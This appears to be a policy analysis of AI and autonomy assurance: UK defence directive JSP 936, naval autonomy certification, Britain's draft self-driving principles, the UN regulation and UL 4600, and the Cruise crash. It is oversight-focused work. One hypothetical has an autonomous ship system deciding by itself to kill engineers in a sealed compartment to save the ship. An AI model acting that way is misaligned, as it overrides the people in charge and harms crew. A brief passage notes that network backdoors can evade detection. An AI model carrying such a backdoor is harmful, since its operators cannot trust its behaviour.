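A hypothetical mine-hunting boat that uses a neural network to recognise other vessels and steer around them illustrates the directive's requirements. Its developers must first compare AI with existing technology. They must then define the boat's operating domain, such as coastal waters in daylight, and limit its behaviour, for example with a maximum speed. As in York's AMLAS method, they need three separate sets of data. They must also show that the boat behaves safely at and beyond the edge of its domain, such as when fog comes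 down.

After an update, the developers must test the boat's old behaviour as well as the new, because retraining can erase some of what a network had learned. Hazards specific to AI go into the boat's main safety case. A team that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it, provided it assesses and manages the extra risk. Where the gaps in assurance are too dangerous, the directive forbids the use of AI.

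Several people have to approve or answer for different parts of this work:

| Who | What they answer for |
|---|---|
| Contractor | Evidence for the safety case |
| Accountable person for the purchase | Whether the risks of the boat as supplied are tolerable and ALARP |
| Duty holder | Whether the risks are tolerable and ALARP in actual use |
| Responsible AI Senior Officer | Assurance of every AI project in their organisation, and accepting the risk of AI that arrives from another |
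| Executive board of each main organisation | A yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, with evidence that others can audit |
| Second Permanent Under Secretary, or exceptionally ministers | Approval of AI uses with a severe or critical ethical risk |

Ethical risk here includes physical harm. Major risks need Ministry-level oversight, for example by the investment committee, while each organisation deals with moderate and minor ones.

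A weakness of these ratings is that they assume the safeguards work, so a team that overrates its safeguards also gets a less senior reviewer. Suppose the risk of the boat hitting a swimmer is severe without its collision monitor and moderate with it. The project then needs no review outside its own organisation, even though the claim that the monitor works is the one that most needs an outside check.

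The Ministry of Defence promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, but the November 2024 version still appears to be in force. That version assigns duties to "top-level budget" organisations, whereas the Ministry's *JSP 815 Defence Safety Management System (SMS)* (2026) uses four newer "Defence Areas", so the list of signatories may need updating. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a newer handbook from the Defence AI Centre as an important indication of the evidence the Ministry expects.

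PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a June 2026 report in which Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight problem areas in applying the directive, including how to judge whether the evidence and argument are adequate. They found the directive a sound basis but thought it needed better methods and guidance.

### "Safe to operate itself safely"

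Peter Spayne, a weapon engineer in the Royal Navy, and his colleagues at Cranfield University think the Navy's existing system doesn't fully cover autonomous vessels. The Navy currently checks that equipment is safe to operate and that its people operate it safely. The first check resembles a car's MOT inspection certificate, and the second a driving licence. An autonomous vessel is both the equipment and its operator. The authorities that certify equipment can't assess the vessel's judgement in the usual way, and those that train crews aren't equipped to examine training data. Spayne and colleagues therefore propose a third certificate, "safe to operate itself safely".

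The example given is a fire on board a ship. An automated system follows a fixed table, in which smoke alone triggers the alarm and smoke with heat also triggers the sprays. An autonomous system would base its decision on where the crew are, the state of the fuel valves and the ship's mission. It might seal the compartment and fill it with gas, killing the engineers inside to save the ship. A chief engineer might have decided differently. Nobody can check such a decision against a table, and a court may later want to know the reasons for it.

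The proposal has six steps, shown here for the mine-hunting boat:

| Step | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Agree on terms, broad requirements and governance before buying | Define what the Navy means by "autonomous" |
| Cartography | Map the requirements and everything the system will interact with | List ferries, fishing boats and the support ship |
| Global risk assessment | Assess known and predicted risks, including those of a handover to a person | Check whether an operator can take over in heavy traffic |
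| Go/no-go | Decide whether the project is feasible and which parts need autonomy | Automate only the sonar search |
| In-service monitoring | Watch the system during development, training and use | Record every near miss |
| Disposal | Plan its withdrawal, secure its data and reuse them for training | Remove secrets from the sonar recordings |

At every step, assessors consider eight layers, from single computations to the effect on nearby communities, which makes 48 sets of questions. The lowest layers correspond to the levels in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's objectives.

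A new system would receive only interim accreditation, for a particular environment. Monitoring results would feed back into the second step, and full accreditation would follow after extensive safe use. The Navy could withdraw either accreditation at any time.

Spayne and colleagues interviewed 20 people from the Ministry and industry. Most confused automation with autonomy, even though they knew existing weapons in detail. They agreed that autonomy should be adjustable, like the volume on a radio. Some developers had left manual controls out of their ships or cars and later had to add them or abandon trials. The interviews were also meant to test the six-step model, but this work was unfinished when the paper appeared. Interviews can show whether experts find the model sensible, but testing whether it can be used to identify an unsafe vessel would require a trial on a real one.

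Spayne and colleagues tentatively concluded that some systems will never qualify. Nobody can know how a system will respond to every new situation, and assurance may cost far more than a crew. They favoured using autonomy sparingly, for example as an emergency mode when the operator is incapacitated. At the time, they considered it unviable to buy systems for widespread use that normally operate autonomously.

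The argument from cost is weaker where the alternative is to send a crew into a minefield, but the problem of gathering evidence is harder to avoid. Spayne and colleagues suggest that a warship's crew could leave before an almost suicidal mission and let the ship fight alone. A ship can hardly build up a long record of such missions, so full accreditation may be most difficult to achieve where autonomy would save the most lives.

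### Certifying a design and licensing a performer

A design certificate relies on what engineers know about a system's program, training data and other internals, including its safeguards, while a licence relies on what an examiner has seen the person or system do. A driving examiner can judge a person after about 40 minutes because people share much of their common sense. Someone who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in a blue coat. Examiners cannot assume this of a neural network, so it needs a much longer and more varied test.

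An update affects the two kinds of evidence differently. A network's record may be a poor guide to how its retrained version will behave, whereas a sailor's licence remains valid after the sailor learns to use a new radar, because sailors who do so don't usually forget how to steer. Design evidence remains more useful if the engineers can show that an update did not change some parts, such as a separate program that limits the boat's speed. It is less useful for the network itself, because engineers can list the new training pictures without knowing what effect they had.

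Several identical boats can build up an operating record faster than one. If each boat runs for 2,000 hours a year, one boat needs 18 months to complete 3,000 hours, while ten need less than two months. If they make no dangerous errors in that time, and the hours resemble future use, the Navy can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of dangerous errors is below one in 1,000 hours. With monthly updates, however, the ten boats would complete only about 1,700 of the 3,000 hours needed on each version.

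The harm also grows with the number of copies. At one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, a single boat would make about two such errors a year, and a fleet of 50 would make about 100. Identical boats also share the same faults, so if the Navy withdrew the licence after an accident, it would logically have to stop every boat with that version and might lose its whole mine-hunting force at once.

A design certificate covers all the copies only if they are identical. Dstl points out that the computer on a vehicle may store numbers less precisely than the one that trained the network, which can alter the network's results. A copy on a boat with a different sonar also receives different inputs. JSP 936 therefore requires teams to analyse such differences when they move AI from one system to another.

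Neither approach reliably finds a backdoor. It may never activate during peacetime patrols, and engineers may not spot it among the network's millions of parameters. Records of where the training data came from offer better protection. An enemy can also change tactics after the boat has qualified. The American think tank CSIS warns in *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* that a system that tested well can fail six months into use. It adds that the Ministry's duty to monitor performance has not yet become concrete contract terms.

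A licence is therefore most useful as an addition to the design certificate. It should specify a software version, a type of vessel and an operating area. After a software update, the licence could at first cover only a few supervised boats.

### Speed, secrecy and independent checks

A reviewer may find it hard to insist on three more months of trials when the delay could hold back equipment that would keep sailors out of a minefield. Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can find a mistake. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, cites secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards as reasons for concern about human control. The industry body techUK (2026) found that governance was developing more slowly than the use of AI in defence. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more transparency, and warn that rapid investment without them may undermine the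 security it is meant to provide.

The Ministry of Defence says careful assurance helps it adopt AI by letting teams find problems early. JSP 936 already makes testing compulsory within the Ministry. According to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025), the defence minister Luke Pollard told MPs that AI from outside suppliers has to meet the same standards.

The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Annex H* (2026) also sets out three levels of checking. The people who do the work check it first, then those who oversee them, and finally reviewers who are fully independent of the part of the Ministry doing the work. According to Ministry of Defence guidance, the Defence Safety Authority regulates safety and investigates accidents under a charter from the Defence Secretary. The Ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes an ethics advisory panel that includes critics.

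This answers only part of the objection. The cover note to JSP 936 calls the directive an "aiming point" and lets teams that cannot yet comply plan a route to compliance. The Authority is independent of the projects it inspects, but its charter comes from the minister whose office is pressing for faster adoption. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record that officials asked the panel about putting the directive into practice rather than taking comments on its text. According to *Supporting Resources*, a page from an ethics tool that Dstl helped create, the public also could not read the directive's second part, on assessing ethical risks.

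Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a published list of a boat's weaknesses would help an enemy. But secrecy need not prevent independent checks, because inspectors with security clearance can examine secret test results. It matters more whether the inspectors can stop a project and whether Parliament can tell if they do. The Ministry could publish how many AI uses it has assigned to each risk level and how many it has rejected, without revealing what any of them can do.

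## Self-driving vehicles and Britain's ten draft principles

The government published Britain's ten draft principles for self-driving road vehicles in June 2026, and Parliament will vote on them. The transport secretary cannot authorise any self-driving vehicles until both Houses approve the principles. Most of the ten describe how a vehicle should behave on the road, whereas York's methods and the nuclear regulators' joint paper mainly concern how developers can show that a system is safe.

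### How the Act uses the principles

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary can authorise a vehicle only if it passes a "self-driving test". The vehicle must have a feature that its makers intend to drive it autonomously and that can do so safely and legally. A vehicle drives autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is watching it or the road in order to intervene immediately. It drives legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low.

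"Safely" means to an "acceptably safe standard", which the Act does not define further. Instead, the transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles and have "particular regard" to it when judging whether a vehicle can drive safely. This probably means the minister could authorise a vehicle that does poorly on one principle, but would need good reasons.

The statement must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer with these vehicles than without them. Later revisions need no vote in favour and take effect after 40 days unless either House objects. A government could therefore raise the standard fairly quickly, but it could not aim below the minimum in the Act.

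Each authorisation specifies where and when the vehicle may drive itself, for example on motorways in dry weather. A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for making sure the vehicle still passes the test. The transport secretary can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction or no longer passes the test anywhere, and can suspend it during an inquiry if either is suspected. The principles guide the judgement about whether the vehicle is still safe, but breaching one is not a separate ground for suspension.

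The transport secretary must also publish a yearly report on how authorised vehicles perform, including how far their performance is consistent with the statement. The first reporting year starts in the month of the first authorisation. If that were October 2027, the first report would cover the year to the end of September 2028.

The principles are still a draft. The consultation on them closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS (2026). In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the transport minister Simon Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that the government would submit the final text for approval in 2027. The government expects the rest of the framework to be in place in the second half of that year.

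### The ten principles

The consultation paper, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes that self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, including temporary restrictions such as roadworks;
2. stay under control at all times, even when something unexpected happens;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
4. adapt their driving to the road and the weather;
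5. behave predictably and signal their intentions clearly;
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision;
8. interact safely with the emergency services and respond to their instructions;
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design, and have a strategy for when they may exceed those limits;
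10. take account of the territory where they will operate.

The last principle also covers the evidence developers use to compare a vehicle with human drivers. The data should come from comparable places and sufficiently represent sober, attentive and law-abiding British drivers.

The department based most of the list on what respondents to its 2025 call for evidence said about good human driving. An examiner can observe much of this behaviour. If a delivery van blocks half a wet street outside a school, for example, a good self-driving car would slow down early, signal, let an oncoming cyclist through and leave room for a child to step out from behind the van. Britain's driving-test agency and its vehicle approval agency have already adapted driving examiners' framework into a set of competencies for automated vehicles, which they intend to use first for commercial pilots.

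The sixth principle is different because one car's behaviour can't show whether road safety in Great Britain has improved. That depends on the whole fleet and on which journeys it replaces. Suppose human drivers cause five deaths per billion miles and self-driving taxis cause four. If the taxis replace a billion miles of human driving, one fewer person dies. But if they also drive 300 million miles empty between passengers, they cause 1.3 × 4 = 5.2 deaths, slightly more than the drivers they replaced. The department expects road safety to improve overall if each vehicle behaves safely, but it might not if the new vehicles add enough traffic.

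### What the draft leaves out

The draft has no principle on cyber resilience (withstanding attacks on the vehicle's computers) or explainability (being able to find out why the vehicle did something). The Department for Transport thinks other parts of the framework can deal with both. Of the 61 people and organisations who answered a question about the excluded principles in 2025, 61 per cent agreed with the department's approach and 26 per cent disagreed (Department for Transport, 2026). In its summary of responses, the department groups the arguments without naming who made them.

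Those who wanted a principle on cyber resilience argued that type approval, the check on a vehicle's design before sale, happens at a fixed point, while attackers keep changing their methods. They also doubted that the existing UN rules on vehicle cyber security, written for cars with human drivers, would be enough. Supporters of explainability said that people can trust a vehicle only if they understand why it acted as it did.

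The department's choice is reasonable for cyber resilience, because an examiner can't see from a vehicle's driving how well it would resist an attack. However, the yearly report has to compare the fleet with the statement, so topics outside the statement may get less attention there. The case for including explainability is stronger, because an investigator may see on video that a car responded badly to a hazard, but needs to know why before judging whether the rest of the fleet would do the same. The 2021 white paper recommends transparency for a similar reason.

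The principles also do not cover the moment when a vehicle hands control back to a person, which may be one of the riskiest parts of a journey. The Act separately requires a vehicle that demands a handover to give the person enough time, keep driving safely in the meantime and cope if nobody takes over. The department also left seat belts, software updates and the sharing of lessons from incidents to other rules.

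### Too low, too vague or about right

The phrase "careful and competent" comes from British driving law, under which a person drives carelessly if their driving falls below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. The Law Commissions, which review the law for the government, consulted on three benchmarks. None won a majority, and the Commissions recommended leaving the choice to ministers. When the previous government proposed "competent and careful" in 2022, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it.

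The 2025 call for evidence drew 80 responses, including 11 from safety and road-user groups, nine from insurers and seven from developers or manufacturers. The department classed none of the respondents as academic organisations or disability groups.

Some respondents argued that the standard was too low because it implied accepting the current number of road deaths, and because machines don't get tired or distracted. One proposal was to require self-driving vehicles to be ten times safer than human drivers. Reaction times show why a human standard can seem unambitious. According to one response, courts treat 1.6 seconds as a reasonable time for a person to notice a hazard and respond. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels 21 metres in that time. A computer that responds in half a second would start braking after about 7 metres, so it might avoid a child whom a careful driver would hit.

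Others found the standard too vague. Some pointed out that court decisions on careless driving set no absolute standard. Members of the public in six government workshops gave it moderate support but often found it ambiguous. One suggestion was to use the advanced driving test as a benchmark. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering how to assess automated lane keeping, defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, a much more demanding standard than passing an ordinary driving test.

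A third group thought the standard was realistic. The government agrees and proposes to set it at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, as a minimum. It gives several reasons:

- The standard is already higher than average driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless.
- It matches the wording of the new UN regulation, so manufacturers would not have to meet a separate British standard.
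- Nobody has defined a higher standard, and most of the behaviour that respondents associated with one was much the same as careful and competent driving.
- Extra requirements would delay self-driving vehicles and any lives they save.

The third reason is weak because anyone who can measure whether a car is as safe as a careful driver can also measure whether it is 20 per cent safer. The lack of a definition is therefore a problem for both standards. The fourth reason is valid only if the vehicles that a stricter standard would delay are safer than the drivers they would replace, which authorisation is supposed to establish. There is also some evidence in favour of a higher standard, as the consultancy DG Cities found that it could significantly increase public support.

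The reason based on the UN regulation is more convincing, but it supports a common minimum rather than an upper limit. But unlike British workplace law, the draft principles contain no duty to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. Once a car was as safe as a careful driver, the principles would not require its maker to fit a £50 sensor, even if the sensor would halve the number of cyclists the car injures. Adding such a duty would partly answer the complaint that the standard is too low, without anyone having to define a better driver.

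### What Waymo's record supports

The department's main evidence that self-driving vehicles can improve safety comes from Waymo, the American company that runs driverless taxis. In the 56.7 million miles its vehicles drove up to January 2025, Waymo reported 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. It also reported 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82 per cent fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists. By September 2025 its vehicles had driven 127 million miles, and Waymo put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at about 90 per cent.

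The larger total makes the estimate more reliable than the earlier one, which was based on only a handful of serious crashes. An insurance study covering 25.3 million miles, using data supplied by Waymo, also suggests a safety benefit, with 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims.

These results compare Waymo with human drivers in general, but the British standard is stricter. Waymo has also compared its software with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watching the road. In simulations of a small set of real fatal crashes, published in 2022, the model driver avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions that another road user had started, and Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent. This comparison is closer to what the Act requires, but it relies on simulations by Waymo itself.

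The American record would not satisfy the tenth principle by itself. British towns have narrower streets, more roundabouts and traffic on the left, and including drunk drivers in the comparison group makes any self-driving car look better. The results are good evidence that a well-developed system can be safer than average drivers where it operates, but much weaker evidence about a different company's car in a British city such as Leeds.

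### Why the draft has no numerical target

Some people suggested a numerical standard, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this mainly because trials in Britain will be too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term. It also noted that risk varies between types of road and that some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Crash figures also become available only once vehicles are in use, after the minister has decided whether to authorise them.

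The rule for test runs without a failure also applies to miles driven, and it supports the first objection. If a fleet averages *r* fatal crashes per mile, its chance of driving *m* miles without one is e^(−*rm*), which falls to 5 per cent when *m* is about 3 ÷ *r*. Driving that far without a fatal crash therefore shows with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below *r*.

About 1,600 people died on Britain's roads in 2024, when vehicles travelled roughly 335 billion miles. That is close to five deaths per billion miles. Treating each death as a separate crash gives *r* = 5 ÷ 1,000,000,000, and the distance needed is

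3 ÷ (5 ÷ 1,000,000,000) = 600 million miles.

Some crashes kill more than one person, so the rate of fatal crashes is slightly lower than the rate of deaths, and the true distance is slightly longer. A fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need 12 years to cover the distance. Waymo's 127 million miles are about a fifth of it.

Even this would only show that the fleet is safer than average. If careful and competent drivers have half as many fatal crashes per mile, showing that the fleet is safer than they are would take 1.2 billion miles. A fleet twice as safe as the average driver would have 1.5 fatal crashes on average in 600 million miles, and only a 22 per cent chance of having none. One fatal crash raises the distance required from 600 million to about 950 million miles. A major software update also weakens the evidence.

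The department is therefore right that nobody could apply a target for deaths when authorising a new vehicle. Its argument is weaker for less serious crashes. Nearly 30,000 people were killed or seriously injured in 2024, or about 90 per billion miles. On the same formula, a fleet would need to drive about 33 million miles without causing a death or serious injury, which the 1,000 taxis would cover in eight months. If they were 85 per cent safer than average, they would have a 64 per cent chance of doing so. The government could therefore leave numbers out of the authorisation test and still set a target for the yearly reports once large fleets are in service. It would have to compare similar roads, since taxis in a city centre meet more pedestrians than cars on a motorway do.

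### Two instruments that require a safety case

A developer can't drive 600 million miles before release, so a regulator has to rely partly on reasoning about how the vehicle works. The UN regulation on automated driving systems and the American standard UL 4600 both require a safety case that sets out this reasoning.

The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the regulation on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that it was expected to enter into force in about a month. But the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, so the regulation can't enter into force before the end of January 2027. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

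A parallel global technical regulation covers countries with other approval systems, such as the United States, China and Canada. The forum established it in June too, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). It is a template, and each country can decide whether to put it into its own law.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes what either text requires of manufacturers. They must have a safety management system, an organised way to find and control risks throughout the vehicle's life. They must submit a safety case and test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. After sale, they must monitor its performance and report significant safety events. The rules apply to systems that do all the driving within a defined operating domain, including those that sometimes ask a person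 to take over.

The UN regulation also requires vehicles to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but leaves manufacturers to decide much of what this means. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, draft guidance treats the phrase as a general concept. Manufacturers may compare the vehicle with a model driver, assess its behaviour or combine approaches, but they should explain their choice and account for national differences. Britain made a similar proposal in May 2026. Two companies could therefore measure their vehicles against different drivers, and the approval authority would have to judge whether each choice was reasonable.

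UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a voluntary standard for the safety of autonomous products. It requires an independently assessed safety case and gives long lists of topics the developer should consider. It does not prescribe a design or a level of safety. The developer has to define acceptable risk and justify the definition.

Its most distinctive requirement is for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold, each linked to a claim in the safety case. Suppose a developer claims that its car detects pedestrians early enough to stop, and expects fewer than ten late detections per 100,000 miles. The indicator counts detections closer than the stopping distance. If the fleet records 40 in 100,000 miles, the claim is false and the developer has to find out why, even if no pedestrian was hurt.

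This gives a warning long before the fleet has driven far enough for anyone to compare deaths. In Britain, many respondents wanted the yearly report to include near misses for the same reason, but some industry respondents thought such measures were neither useful nor practical. A total count of near misses may mean little without context. UL 4600 provides that context by requiring the developer to state beforehand which claim each count would undermine.

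| | Britain's draft principles | UN regulation | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Careful and competent driving | Safety case, safety management and monitoring | Safety case with performance indicators |
| Who judges | Transport secretary | Vehicle approval authority | Independent assessor |
| Legal force | Guides authorisation, once Parliament approves | Binding in countries that apply it, once in force | Voluntary |
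| Level of safety | Careful and competent driver | Competent and careful driver | Developer defines and justifies it |

Fixed technical rules suit learned software badly, although they would be easier to enforce. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, explain that conventional standards sort safety functions into levels and list suitable measures for each level. The most demanding level allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands, whereas a typical learned classifier is wrong between once in 10 and once in 1,000 times. Adding a list of measures for machine learning would not close this gap. Adler and Klaes therefore want developers to argue that their chosen measures are enough for the particular system.

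Some respondents in Britain objected that safety cases rely too much on what manufacturers provide, and compared this unfavourably with the way regulators treat new drivers and new medicines. Leveson's warning about confirmation bias in safety cases supports their objection. Britain's two-stage system offers some protection, because a vehicle will first need type approval, which will include the UN safety case, and then authorisation under the Act, for which the government will judge how it drives. The second stage matters because countries that apply the UN regulation recognise each other's approvals, so a foreign authority may have examined the safety case without considering British road conditions, such as roundabouts.

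Industry respondents asked the government not to duplicate the UN requirements. Checking the same documents twice would waste time, but watching how the vehicle drives is a different kind of check. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, also warns against treating the UN rules as a definitive validation of the technology.

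### Cruise's crash in October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres, at up to roughly 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

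Engineers hired by Cruise to investigate found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was supposed to move the taxi out of traffic. A camera captured the woman's legs, but the software did not track her. The engineers concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

The second movement was clearly wrong under the British draft, because the taxi failed to respond properly to a hazard (principle 3) and to minimise harm after something had gone wrong (principle 6). Under the Act, the transport secretary could have suspended the authorisation on suspicion while investigators established what had happened. But the principles would probably not have led anyone to discover the fault beforehand, since an examiner who watched the taxi in ordinary traffic for a month would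 almost certainly not have seen a person trapped underneath it.

Driving more miles would not have reliably exposed the fault either. Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless taxis had covered about 5 million. The chance of seeing such a crash in that distance is 39 per cent at the higher rate and 5 per cent at the lower one.

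A safety case had a better chance of revealing it. Under the UN regulation, a manufacturer has to show that its fallback strategies are safe, including pulling over after a collision. The manufacturer might claim that the taxi will not move after a collision if anyone could be underneath. A reviewer could then ask how the taxi detects this, and would learn that it relies on software that estimates which side was hit. The reviewer would naturally ask next for evidence of how often that estimate is wrong.

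Under UL 4600, how often the software misclassified collisions would be an indicator. Cruise could have measured it by having staff review every minor collision and compare what happened with the software's classification. If the safety case assumed one mistake in 100 and staff found three in the first 20 collisions, Cruise would have had reason to change the response to collisions before anyone was trapped. This depends on somebody having written a claim about the error rate, and a team that never imagined a person under the taxi would have had no reason to count these mistakes.

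After the crash, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would stay still in more cases. Never moving after a collision is safer for someone underneath the taxi, but could be dangerous on a railway crossing. A developer would have to justify how the taxi responds in each situation, perhaps by having a person check the cameras remotely before it moves.

Cruise's first reports to the American road safety regulator left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000, before General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. The UN regulation requires vehicles to record safety-relevant data and keep them available for oversight, which would let investigators detect such dragging without relying on the company's account. In Britain,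 withholding safety information about an authorised vehicle, or giving false information, can be a crime under the Automated Vehicles Act.
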